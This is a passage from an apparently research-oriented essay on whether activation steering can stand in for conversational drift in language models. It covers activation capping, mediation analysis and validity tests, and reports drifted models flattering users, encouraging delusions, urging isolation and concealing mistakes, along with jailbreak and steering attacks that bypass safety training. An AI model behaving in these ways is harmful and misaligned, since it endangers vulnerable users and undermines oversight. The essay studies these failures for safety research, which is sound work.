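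The second condition is the useful one for judging whether steering can stand in for drift. If the behaviour disappears when the model rereads the transcript without steering, the vector or the altered stored states were sustaining it, and the transcript can't stand in for a drifted conversation. If the behaviour continues, the text alone can sustain it. That could be imitation, since a model that has flattered the user in ten replies may well do so in the eleventh. But drift may also consist largely of a model imitating its own earlier replies, so imitation wouldn't rule out a shared cause.

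Steered transcripts may not resemble drifted ones, because text can produce an internal state that no real conversation would lead to. For example, if steering makes a model call itself Ka'zion, rereading that reply produces the internal state of a model that has called itself Ka'zion, even if no real conversation would have led to that reply. One check is to compare the probability the unsteered model assigns to each steered reply, given the conversation so far, with the probability it assigns to replies from real drifted conversations. If the steered replies are far less probable, the vector has produced a conversation that the model would rarely produce by itself.

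The tester picks the trait in advance by choosing the steering vector. A tester who steers a model to flatter the user for ten replies can see what else follows from the flattery, such as weaker refusals, but not whether a long conversation would have produced it without steering.

The method saves work only if the steered conversation is short, because fifty steered turns take as long to generate as fifty ordinary ones. If five steered turns are enough, the 200 scenarios need about 1,000 replies instead of 10,000, plus one final reply each. The tester would first have to show that a model behaves the same way after five steered turns as it does after fifty ordinary ones. None of these studies made that comparison.

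## Whether blocking the steered direction stops drift

If adding a vector to a model's activations makes it flatter its user, then pushing the activations along that direction is enough to cause flattery. But a long conversation might produce flattery by another route. To test whether drift needs the direction, an experimenter has to run the conversation without steering, prevent the activations from moving along that direction, and see whether the model still drifts toward flattery.

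### How activation capping works

Lu and colleagues built a tool for this, which they call activation capping. It changes the activation h on each token as follows:

> h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length one, h·v is the projection of h on v, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 2. The activation (−1, 4) has a projection of −1, which is 3 below τ, so the cap adds 3v and the activation becomes (2, 4). The activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3, which is above τ, so the cap leaves it unchanged. Unlike a steering vector, which adds the same amount to every token, the cap adds only enough to raise the projection to τ.

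Lu and colleagues chose τ from the projections of the replies they had used to build the axis. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful replies and preserving abilities. They note that the default Assistant's average projection lies at about the same point. If so, the cap changes ordinary replies as well as extreme departures, because many tokens in an ordinary reply fall below the average and the cap raises them.

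Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once, probably because attention keeps bringing in information from the conversation at later layers. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### What capping did to harmful replies

The main test used 1,100 prompts that each told the model to play a harmful character, such as an extremist, and then asked one question. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

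This is a large effect, but the jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave about a quarter to a third of the replies harmful. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and threshold partly for their results on these prompts, so the figure is probably a little optimistic. Most importantly, the prompts name the harmful character outright, so the result shows that capping helps a model resist an assigned persona, but not that it prevents one from developing over many turns.

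The evidence on drift over long conversations comes from a few replays, including those of the conversations with the deluded user and the two isolated users. Lu and colleagues sent the same user messages with the cap on. The capped models' replies were more cautious about the delusions and encouraged the isolated users to seek other people, and Llama's replies identified the suicidal messages as a sign of serious distress.

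These results are encouraging, but Lu and colleagues had selected the conversations because they went wrong. Replies vary from run to run, so some conversations might have gone better the second time even without a cap. Repeated replays with and without it would show how much of the improvement is due to capping. Because the user's messages stayed the same, the replays may also understate the benefit, as replays of any early intervention do. However, they could overstate it if the model becomes more cautious because the user oddly ignores everything it has just said.

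Lu and colleagues measured the projections in these replays at the middle layer but applied the cap at later layers. A change at a later layer cannot directly affect an earlier one, even on later tokens, so the cap could not have directly kept Qwen's projection in the normal range during the capped jailbreak conversation. The model must have written different text, which then kept its middle layers closer to the Assistant.

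### When restoring the projection did not help

Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result with drift from coding sessions. In Qwen 3 32B, they measured how far the projection on the Assistant Axis had fallen compared with a fresh chat. They then added a vector along the axis at layer 32, scaled to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times that gap. The projection recovered steadily, but the answers to personal questions did not become more Assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24 points on the scale from 0 to 3.

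If the low projection at that layer had caused the change in behaviour, closing the gap should have reversed it. But the experiment used only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues needed at least several, and there was no separate check on whether the vector had made the replies less fluent. The behaviours also differ, and naming a favourite programming language may depend on a different direction from encouraging a lonely user to withdraw.

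### Calculating a mediated share

Blocking a direction will often reduce drift without stopping it. The mediated share expresses how much of the change depends on the direction:

> mediated share = (drifted rate − rate with the direction blocked) ÷ (drifted rate − fresh rate)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model encourages a user's delusions in 5% of fresh chats and in 35% of conversations at turn fifty, and that blocking the direction lowers the turn-fifty rate to 17%. Blocking removes 18 of the 30 percentage points of the rise, so the mediated share is 60%. If blocking a random direction lowers the rate to 33%, about 7% of the rise disappears after any interference of that kind, and only about 53% is specific to the chosen direction.

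A control that uses a random direction is fair only if it moves each activation as far as the real cap does. Capping the random direction changes almost nothing, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, drift barely moves the activations along a direction picked at random.

The shares of different directions also need not add up to 100%. If two directions can each produce the behaviour alone, blocking only one has no effect, so both shares are zero. If the behaviour needs both, each share is 100%. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention that some parts of a model are normally idle but take over when an experimenter disables another part. A low share can therefore underestimate what the direction does in an undisturbed model.

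An experiment on advice shows how the calculation can go wrong with real data. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo-3-7B to challenge people constructively when their situation called for it. They found the direction in which each version's replies had shifted, and replaced its projection on that direction with the original model's average. The table gives the percentage of suitable cases in which the model challenged the user, and the share that the formula would give.

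| Training | Original model | Trained model | Direction blocked | Random direction blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating selected replies | 16 | 43 | 39 | 43 | 15% |
| Preferring selected replies to others | 16 | 21 | 14 | 21 | 140% |

Blocking the direction in the second model reduced the behaviour to below its level before training, so the 140% figure cannot be read as a share of the whole. The average quality rating also fell, from 4.53 to 4.24 out of 7. Kumar and colleagues decline to say what percentage of the effect the direction mediates, partly because some models lacked random controls and because they used some of the same cases to find the direction and to test it. They also warn that their random directions may not have disturbed the model as much as the real ones did.

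### A push that works whatever the cause

Even a clean share of 60% might be weak evidence that drift acts through the steered direction. A push towards the Assistant may suppress bad behaviour whatever caused it, just as aspirin lowers a fever whatever the infection. In the invented example, the cap roughly halved the rate of replies that encouraged delusions. A cap that halves such replies in any setting would produce the same figure even if the conversation had acted through something else.

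There is good evidence that one direction can correct behaviour with several causes. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress. For each trait, they found a direction that separates good replies from bad ones and a boundary along it. Two of their methods change a token's activation only if its projection onto the direction is on the wrong side of the boundary. One moves the projection to a typical good value, and the other reflects it across the boundary, so that with a boundary of 2, a projection of −1 becomes 5.

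In single replies from Llama, the best settings raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100 and compassion to between about 71 and 78. The effects lasted through 5-turn conversations about mistakes and 10-turn conversations with a distressed user, and the text stayed coherent. A constant steering vector also restored both traits, but it caused more repetition, and the text became less coherent over the ten turns. These results suggest that a correction can last through an open-ended conversation, but the bad instruction was present from the first turn, so they measure resistance to a prompt rather than to gradual drift.

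The same honesty direction also worked on dishonesty that no such prompt had caused. When Llama agents played Among Us, a game that rewards some players for lying, steering the liars raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 80 or 95%, depending on the method. In a Llama model trained on risky financial advice, steering raised the score on an honesty test from 46% to 75 or 79%. The model had scored 56% before that training, so steering made it more honest than it was originally, rather than just undoing the damage. We therefore can't tell from steering's success what the training had changed.

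However, capping did not improve the advice of a model that Kumar and colleagues had trained to imitate human advice from Reddit. The training had made the model harsher and moved its replies away from the Assistant. With caps at three different thresholds, the quality of its advice stayed at 2.92 to 2.99 out of 7, compared with 2.98 without a cap, and contempt stayed at 4 to 5% of replies. This is some evidence that capping does not improve every bad reply, but they did not check whether the cap had kept the projection within the intended limit, and habits from training may be harder to change than those from a conversation.

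The most direct control is to produce the same behaviour without a long conversation. A tester could instruct a fresh model to encourage delusions, adjust the instruction until it does so 35% of the time, and apply the same cap. If the rate again falls to 17%, the cap probably works on replies that encourage delusions in general. If the rate hardly falls, the result from the long conversation is much more specific to drift. It would also help to set the cap's threshold at each model's level early in the conversation, so that the cap can't make the model more Assistant-like than it was before drifting.

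Ding and colleagues' test of a short reminder that the model is an AI shows why such a comparison matters. After long coding sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 followed strict formatting instructions in 82.1% of cases. The reminder raised this to 90.2%, and a placebo exchange with the same structure but no mention of the model's identity raised it to 89.4%. Without the placebo, the result would have looked like evidence that the model made formatting errors because it had lost its identity. On personal questions, however, the reminder did better than the placebo by 0.91 points out of 3.

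### Damage that looks like a cure

Blocking a direction could also reduce harmful replies by damaging an ability the model needs to write them. A model that can no longer follow the conversation may give a vague answer, which a judge would count as harmless.

Lu and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that the capped model still works. Its test scores were preserved, and in the capped jailbreak conversation Qwen would still play the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. But the tests consist of short tasks, and a cap could preserve performance on those while making the model worse at following a long conversation.

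Selective methods can also do this kind of damage. Herbster and colleagues found that moving tokens to a typical honest value lowered Llama's general abilities, because much ordinary text containing no lies lay near or below the boundary. Reflecting tokens across the boundary did less harm, because tokens just below it moved only slightly. Activation capping has the same advantage, because it adds only enough to bring a token up to the threshold.

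To check whether the cap damages the model, a tester could run it in long conversations that cause little drift and ask about details from early turns. In conversations that do drift, judges should rate relevance and coherence as well as harm. If harmful replies become rarer while the model still responds to what the user wrote, damage probably doesn't explain the drop.

### Acting through an unused pathway

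Makelov and colleagues describe a subtler error, in which a direction seems to carry the cause of a behaviour but actually works through a part of the network that is normally idle. They illustrate it with a network that has three internal numbers and computes its output as

> output = 2 × second number + third number

For any input x, the three numbers are x, 0 and x, so the output is also x. The input affects the output only through the third number, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

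Suppose the output represents how Assistant-like a model is, and a conversation lowers it from 5 to 1. An experimenter who doesn't know how the network works caps a direction that weights the first two numbers equally, using the direction's level in a fresh chat as the threshold.

| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Drifted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drifted and capped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

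The projection on this direction fell during the conversation because the first number fell. The cap makes up the difference by adding 2 to each of the first two numbers, and the increase in the second number returns the output to 5. The mediated share is 100%, even though nothing in the direction caused the drift.

Something similar happens in a real model. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, GPT-2 Small correctly names Mary as the recipient. Makelov and colleagues searched inside one layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Swapping the activations along this direction between two versions of the sentence reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect later computation, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping all the activations at that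 point slightly strengthened the preference, so the direction appeared to have an effect that the full set of activations did not.

They ran the same test on the main activations that each layer passes to the next, which capping also changes. The swap reversed the preference there, even after they removed the part that the relevant attention heads don't read. They recommend working at this point in the network because all the information about a token has to pass through it.

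Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that the test can reject directions that everyone accepts. They apply it to the third number in the small network, which does carry the signal. Changing the input from 1 to 5 along that direction should give an output of 5, but after the trimming they get only 1.8. However, they get this figure only because the trimmed direction is left at its reduced length, and scaling it back to length one gives 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 when trimmed and rescaled in the same way, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The small network is therefore a poor place to judge the test, and the results from GPT-2 are stronger evidence.

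The Assistant Axis seems less exposed to this error than the direction inside GPT-2's layer, because it lies in the main activations and Lu and colleagues computed it from averages without searching for the direction with the largest effect. But they built it from role-play, so it could combine a part that changes during drift without affecting behaviour with a part that strongly affects harmful replies but changes only during role-play. Capping the axis would then reduce harm in a drifted conversation, as capping does in the small network.

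A tester can check for this by comparing the later layers in fresh, drifted and capped conversations while the model reads the same reply in all three. If drift works through the axis, the cap should return those layers to roughly their fresh state. If the cap produces activity that is absent from both the fresh and the drifted conversation, like the 2 in the table, it is suppressing the behaviour through a mechanism that drift did not use.

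## Tests that separate a shared cause from a shared symptom

Blocking a direction is one of six experiments a laboratory could run on an open-weight model to test how far steering can stand in for drift.

| Test | Held fixed | Measured | Controls | Result that counts against the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched rates | The scenarios and the average rate of one behaviour | Rates of the other behaviours | Random vectors of equal size; a prompt that asks for the behaviour | The other rates differ |
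| Internal shift | The words of the reply | Direction, token profile and layer of the shift | Random vectors; a neutral conversation of equal length | The vector doesn't resemble what drift adds to an ordinary long conversation |
| Swapped history | The last message and the total length | Behaviour after different histories | Filler text; neutral conversations | The behaviour depends on particular earlier turns or their order |
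| Blocked direction | The user and the scenarios | Drift with and without the block | Random changes of equal size; the same behaviour produced by an instruction | Drift continues, or the block works equally well whatever caused the behaviour |
| Recovery | All messages after the cause stops | How fast the behaviour fades | A conversation that never drifted | One model recovers much faster than the other |
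| Ranking of fixes | The fixes, monitors and scenarios | How much each fix helps and each monitor catches | A placebo fix | A fix or monitor does well on one model and badly on the other |

A tester mainly needs the matched rates to estimate how often a model misbehaves at turn fifty, and needs the ranking to choose a fix. The other tests matter most for judging whether steering and drift share a cause.

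Many AI evaluations lack checks like these. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Comparing a steered model with real long conversations would be a roughly equivalent check. Where the articles defined what they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested.

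"Drift" has the same problem, since it covers flattery, losing a role and changing opinions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of such a concept separately, so the laboratory should choose specific behaviours before it starts. It could then test whether one underlying variable explains several of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does something similar, using statistical models to explain benchmark scores by a smaller set of capabilities.

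### Matching one behaviour and comparing the others

The tester adjusts the steering strength until the two models flatter the user equally often. Because the tester produces this match, evidence of a shared cause has to come from what the adjustment can't control, such as which scenarios bring out the flattery and how often each model makes factual errors.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that two different methods of measuring a psychological trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Any score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test.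 The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy itself.

For steering, the behaviours are the traits, and the long conversation and the steering vector are the two methods. The table shows invented correlations across 200 scenarios.

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flattery in the drifted model and flattery in the steered model | 0.50 |
| Flattery in the drifted model and factual errors in the steered model | 0.45 |
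| Flattery in the steered model and factual errors in the steered model | 0.80 |

Drifted flattery has a correlation of 0.50 with steered flattery, but it correlates almost as strongly with steered errors, and the two steered behaviours also correlate with each other. Perhaps some scenarios are easy to disrupt with any vector. The 0.50 would be good evidence that the vector reproduces flattery in particular only if it were clearly the highest of the three correlations.

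Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests often fail to meet this standard. If steering failed too, that would show that much of the steered model's behaviour comes from the steering method, but steering could still be useful.

Ding and colleagues have published results that could serve as a target. They averaged the drift gap over six models for five kinds of personal question. The gap was 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user ("Are we friends?"), 0.61 for questions about coding and the model itself, 0.42 for preferences, 0.40 for experiences, and only 0.09 for identity ("Who are you?").

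A tester could steer a model until it reproduces the 0.61 and then compare the other four. Steering away from the Assistant seems most likely to fail on identity, because it led Qwen, in an assigned role, to claim it was born in São Paulo.

Some behaviours don't allow a fair comparison between steering and a long conversation. Ding and colleagues had three models continue a recorded coding session at a point where the next step was a tool call, such as a command to open a file. The models chose arguments closer to the recorded ones after reading the session itself than after reading an unrelated session of equal length. The gain came mostly when the next step continued the same task, probably because the session contained file paths and error messages the model needed. A steered model in a fresh chat lacks this information, so it would do worse however the vector changed its character.

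The laboratory should exclude such behaviours or give both models the missing facts. It has to choose before seeing the results, because afterwards it could blame almost any mismatch on missing information.

The test should also include a fresh model given a one-line instruction to flatter the user. If the instruction reproduces the other behaviours just as well as the vector does, the vector's match gives no special reason to think that it acts on the variable behind drift.

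Neither Lu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues matched a steered model to a drifted one and compared the remaining behaviours.

### Comparing the shifts inside the model

The context-induced shift is the change that a conversation causes in the activations on a fixed reply. Any long conversation will cause some shift, so the tester needs to subtract the shift caused by a neutral conversation of the same length.

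A steering vector can resemble the activation shift from a drifted conversation while capturing only what long conversations have in common. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a long drifted conversation shifts an activation by (3, 4), a long neutral one shifts it by (3, 0), and the steering vector is (1, 0). The vector's cosine similarity with the drifted shift is 0.6, far above the roughly zero expected of a random vector in a real model. But its similarity with the difference between the two shifts, (0, 4), is zero, so it reproduces none of the change specific to drift.

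The pass mark should be how closely the shifts from different drifted conversations usually resemble each other, after the same subtraction. It can't be an exact match, because Mishra and colleagues proved that one is almost surely impossible.

A constant vector has the same size on every token at the layer where the tester adds it, so comparing token profiles at that layer would only confirm that the vector is constant. In later layers, the vector's effect may be larger on some tokens than on others. The tester can check whether these are the tokens that the conversation changes most, such as the start of a sentence that could go on to flatter the user.

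To find the relevant layers, the tester can use a distinction from Heyman and Vandeputte, who separate the total shift an instruction has caused up to a given layer from the part that layer adds itself. To isolate that part, they give the layer the activations from a run with the instruction, but replace those on the instruction's tokens with activations from a run without it. For drift, the tester could replace the activations on the earlier turns with those from a neutral conversation. If many layers each add part of the shift, it will be hard to imitate all their contributions with a vector at one layer.

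Lampinen and colleagues offer a hint about which layers to test. In Gemma 3 27B, they found that the reversal of the factuality direction appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the direction could be read reliably, and remained fairly stable in later layers. This would be consistent with the effect of a vector added at about that depth, but the result covers only one direction and two conversations.

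Internal comparisons can also give different results from comparisons of text. For some instructions that a single direction described poorly, Heyman and Vandeputte got better steering by training a vector to produce the right words than by training it to reproduce the instruction's activations. A vector trained to produce the right words could therefore pass the test of matched rates but fail an internal comparison.

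Neither Heyman and Vandeputte nor Mishra and colleagues ran this test on long conversations with neutral ones for comparison.

### Keeping the last message and changing the history

A tester can check whether drift accumulates by sending the same final message after different histories. One design keeps every conversation at 40 turns and varies how many turns encourage the user's delusions, with neutral turns making up the rest. The table uses invented numbers to show how often replies would encourage delusions under three explanations.

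| Delusional turns out of 40 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn adds a little | 5% | 9% | 13% | 20% | 35% |
| The model responds to the kind of conversation | 5% | 33% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Only the last message matters | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If only the last message matters, the tester can send it in a fresh chat, without steering or a long conversation. If the kind of conversation matters, a short replay is enough. If every turn adds a little, steering could save more work, but the tester first has to measure how the behaviour changes with conversation length to know which steering strength to use at each length.

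The tester should also vary the order, for instance by putting the same 20 delusional turns at the beginning or the end. It also helps to remove a single exchange, such as one in which the model promised never to contradict the user. A vector can summarise the average effect of a history, but if removing one promise changes the reply, that average has left out something important.

The final message has to make sense after every conversation history. "I did what you said about my sister" would not fit a history that covers only recipes. A request for help planning the weekend fits almost any history, and a drifted model could still respond by recommending that the user spend it alone.

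Ding and colleagues ran part of this test by asking the same personal questions after several kinds of text. Scores after the original session were 0.20 points lower than after meaningless filler and 0.68 points lower than in a fresh chat. A tester who compared only with the fresh chat would greatly overestimate how much the session's content changed the scores. Shuffling the session or replacing it with another real one changed the gap by less than 0.02. This result favours the second explanation for coding sessions, but it may not hold for a user who becomes more isolated with each turn.

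A story that makes the same claims as the conversation would be another good control, as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues varied the number of drifting turns while keeping the total length the same.

### Blocking the direction and removing the cause

The blocking test should run every conversation in a fixed set with and without the cap, including those that never went wrong, so that the mediated share isn't estimated from hand-picked cases.

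Adding a reminder to the blocking test takes little extra work. Ding and colleagues found that their short reminder restored Assistant-like answers, but they didn't measure whether it also restored the projection on the Assistant Axis. If the behaviour recovers while the projection stays low, recovery doesn't require movement along the axis. Their other experiment raised Qwen's projection without improving its answers, but it did so by adding a vector, so it was not a blocking test.

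In the recovery test, the tester removes whatever is causing the behaviour and watches it fade. This means turning off the vector for the steered model and changing to a neutral subject for the drifted one. Both then receive the same ten messages, as does a model that never drifted.

Suppose the drifted model and the steered model both start with a flattery rate 24 percentage points above normal. In the drifted model, the excess falls to 18 points and then 13.5, so three quarters of it remains after each reply. In the steered model, it falls to 6 points and then 1.5, so only a quarter remains after each reply. Something in the drifted conversation is sustaining the flattery, and steering has not reproduced it.

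A drifted model and a steered model may behave differently just because their contexts contain different amounts of text. After fifty turns, the drifted model can copy dozens of its own flattering replies, while a briefly steered model has only a few. The transcripts being compared need equal numbers of flattering replies, or the test will mostly measure the difference in length. The cause also can't be removed as cleanly from the drifted model as from the steered one, because the old turns stay in its context.

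Existing recovery experiments, such as the self-criticism after the chakras conversation, cover only models that drifted during a conversation. Ding and colleagues also tested how long reminders last in Claude Sonnet 5. Reminding the model that it is an AI kept scores near the maximum for about 100 further replies, while the benefit of restating the user's original goal faded. Repeating these experiments on a steered model would show whether it recovers in the same way.

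### Ranking the fixes

Steering can help a tester choose between fixes only if it ranks them in roughly the right order. In this invented example, both models encourage delusions in 35% of replies without a fix. The table shows how many percentage points each fix removes.

| Fix | Drifted model | Steered model | Drifted rank | Steered rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the reply | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
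| Reminder of the instructions | 15 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation capping | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety note in the system prompt | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Request for shorter replies | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. With n fixes, and d as the difference between a fix's two ranks, it is

> 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The rank differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Steering correctly identifies the best and worst fixes, but it ranks the reminder fourth, although the reminder is the second-best fix for drift. A laboratory that kept the top two fixes from the steered model would discard the reminder in favour of a cap that is a third less effective against drift. With only five fixes, about 12% of random orderings would also score 0.70 or more.

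The reminder could fail under steering because it works through attention. If attention were spread evenly, 200 tokens of instructions would receive only about 1% of it after a 20,000-token conversation, and a reminder of the same length would double that share. In a fresh chat with a 100-token question, the instructions would already receive 67%, and the reminder would raise this only to 80%.

If drift comes partly from the instructions losing influence, a reminder repairs part of the cause. In the steered model, the instructions haven't lost influence. It misbehaves because the tester adds a vector at every new token, regardless of what attention retrieves from the prompt. A reminder can still help a little by pushing the other way. Activation capping is better suited to the steered model, because it acts directly on the activations that steering has shifted.

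Mishra and colleagues report a real case of this kind, although it concerns jailbreaks rather than drift. A simple text jailbreak succeeded on 93% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, and steering succeeded on 99%. On a version with additional safety training, the text jailbreak never worked, but steering still succeeded on 91%. A test that used only steering would have suggested that the training had almost no effect.

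The ranking of monitors can also change between a fresh chat and a long conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested a method for finding a factuality direction without labelled answers. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of general factual questions correctly in a fresh chat. After long conversations, these directions often did worse than chance, even on general questions.

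Ding and colleagues published half of the comparison of fixes by ranking several reminders on drifted conversations. Stating the reminder twice without an example scored 2.99 out of 3, slightly better than stating it once with an example. Chia, Wong and Pan's protective prompts for steered models provide something like the other half. Neither group tried the same fixes on both drifted and steered models.

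The ranking of fixes can also depend on the behaviour being tested. When Ding and colleagues used only the sentence about being an AI, answers to personal questions recovered almost fully, but models followed the formatting instruction only about 30% of the time. Using only the example command raised this to about 95% but did not reduce the drift in personal answers.

Small samples can also produce a wrong ranking. An early pilot by Ding and colleagues, with five responses per condition, put Claude Haiku 4.5's drift gap at 0.60 after one step. With 25 responses, the gap was 0.24 and no longer distinguishable from zero. In the invented example, the reminder leaves a harmful rate of 20% and the cap leaves 25%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,100 conversations per fix. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty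 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

At fifty turns each, 1,100 conversations would require 55,000 replies for every fix, which is the work a stand-in is meant to avoid. For fixes that act only on the final reply, the laboratory can reuse stored transcripts and generate only that reply. It can also test every fix on the same transcripts, which removes some of the random variation between fixes.

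### What animal models of depression missed

Antidepressant researchers have long had to choose treatments by testing them on substitutes for patients. *The validity of animal models of depression* (Willner, 1984) assessed 18 animal models for three kinds of validity. A model has face validity if it looks like depression, predictive validity if it correctly identifies the drugs that help patients, and construct validity if there are sound theoretical reasons to think it involves the same process. For steering, these correspond roughly to producing similar text, ranking fixes correctly and sharing a cause with the behaviour it stands in for.

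One widely used animal model of depression relied on reserpine, a drug that gives animals drooping eyelids and a low body temperature. The older antidepressants reversed both effects, so researchers used the test to screen new drugs. But it missed mianserin and trazodone, two newer antidepressants with a different structure, and gave positive results for stimulants and antihistamines, which are not antidepressants. Willner compared drugs' potency in the model with their potency in patients and found rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.43, neither statistically significant.

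Like mianserin, a reminder that works through attention helps in the real case, here a long conversation, by a route that the substitute, steering, doesn't reproduce. A laboratory that develops its fixes on steered models could keep finding new ways to counteract a vector and overlook fixes that work differently.

False positives are possible too. In another animal model, antidepressants strengthened the effects of amphetamine, apparently because they slowed its breakdown in the liver and let more of it reach the brain. Similarly, a fix could weaken the steering vector's effect without affecting the causes of drift. If it made the language model's activations longer, for example, a vector of fixed length would change them proportionally less.

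Willner also points out that potencies are hard to correlate when most of the drugs work at similar doses. In the same way, if five fixes each remove between 9 and 11 points, their order will be mostly noise, so the laboratory should include some fixes it expects to be strong and some it expects to be useless.

*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) describes how researchers moved from modelling whole disorders to modelling their component parts. Steering might benefit from the same change, with one vector standing in for increased agreement with the user rather than for drift as a whole.

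The analogy fails in two ways. A rat and a patient are different organisms, but a steered model and a drifted model have the same weights, and researchers can read all their activations and run the same conversation repeatedly, which makes a shared cause much easier to establish. Willner could also check the animal models against about two dozen drugs already used on patients, but there is no comparable list of fixes known to work on drift in real conversations. Researchers therefore have to find out what works on drifted models before they can judge steering as a substitute.

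### What surrogate endpoints require

Clinical trials also use substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, to save time. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict condition for surrogates. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and once it is known, knowing which treatment a patient received must add no information about that outcome. Tumour shrinkage fails this condition if a drug shrinks tumours but has fatal side effects, because patients with equally shrunken tumours would die at different rates with and without the drug.

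The condition applies neatly to the projection on a steering direction, which a tester might use as a quick measure of whether a fix has worked:

> harmful rate, given the projection and the fix = harmful rate, given the projection

Suppose that among drifted replies with the same projection, 20% are harmful without a reminder and 8% are harmful with one. The reminder must then reduce harm at least partly through something other than the projection, so choosing fixes by how far they restore the projection would undervalue the reminder.

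Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol, even though both aim to prevent heart disease. Similarly, if a laboratory showed that steering ranks different kinds of activation capping correctly, it would still have no reason to trust steering's ranking of reminders, so each new type of fix needs its own check on drifted conversations.

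This analogy fits the projection better than the steered model. A tumour's response can lie on the causal path from treatment to survival, and the trial measures response and survival in the same patient. A steered run is separate from the drifted run, so nothing in it causes the drifted model's behaviour. Prentice's condition therefore can't validate the steered model directly, and the laboratory has to rely on agreement across many fixes.

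In medicine, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the condition as conceptually important but of limited practical use. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that a surrogate can satisfy it without causing the outcome, for example when a common cause affects both. Comparing patients who happen to have the same tumour response does not involve setting that response experimentally, but researchers can set the projection in a language model. They could hold it at the same value in drifted conversations with and without the reminder, and check whether the reminder still reduces harmful replies.
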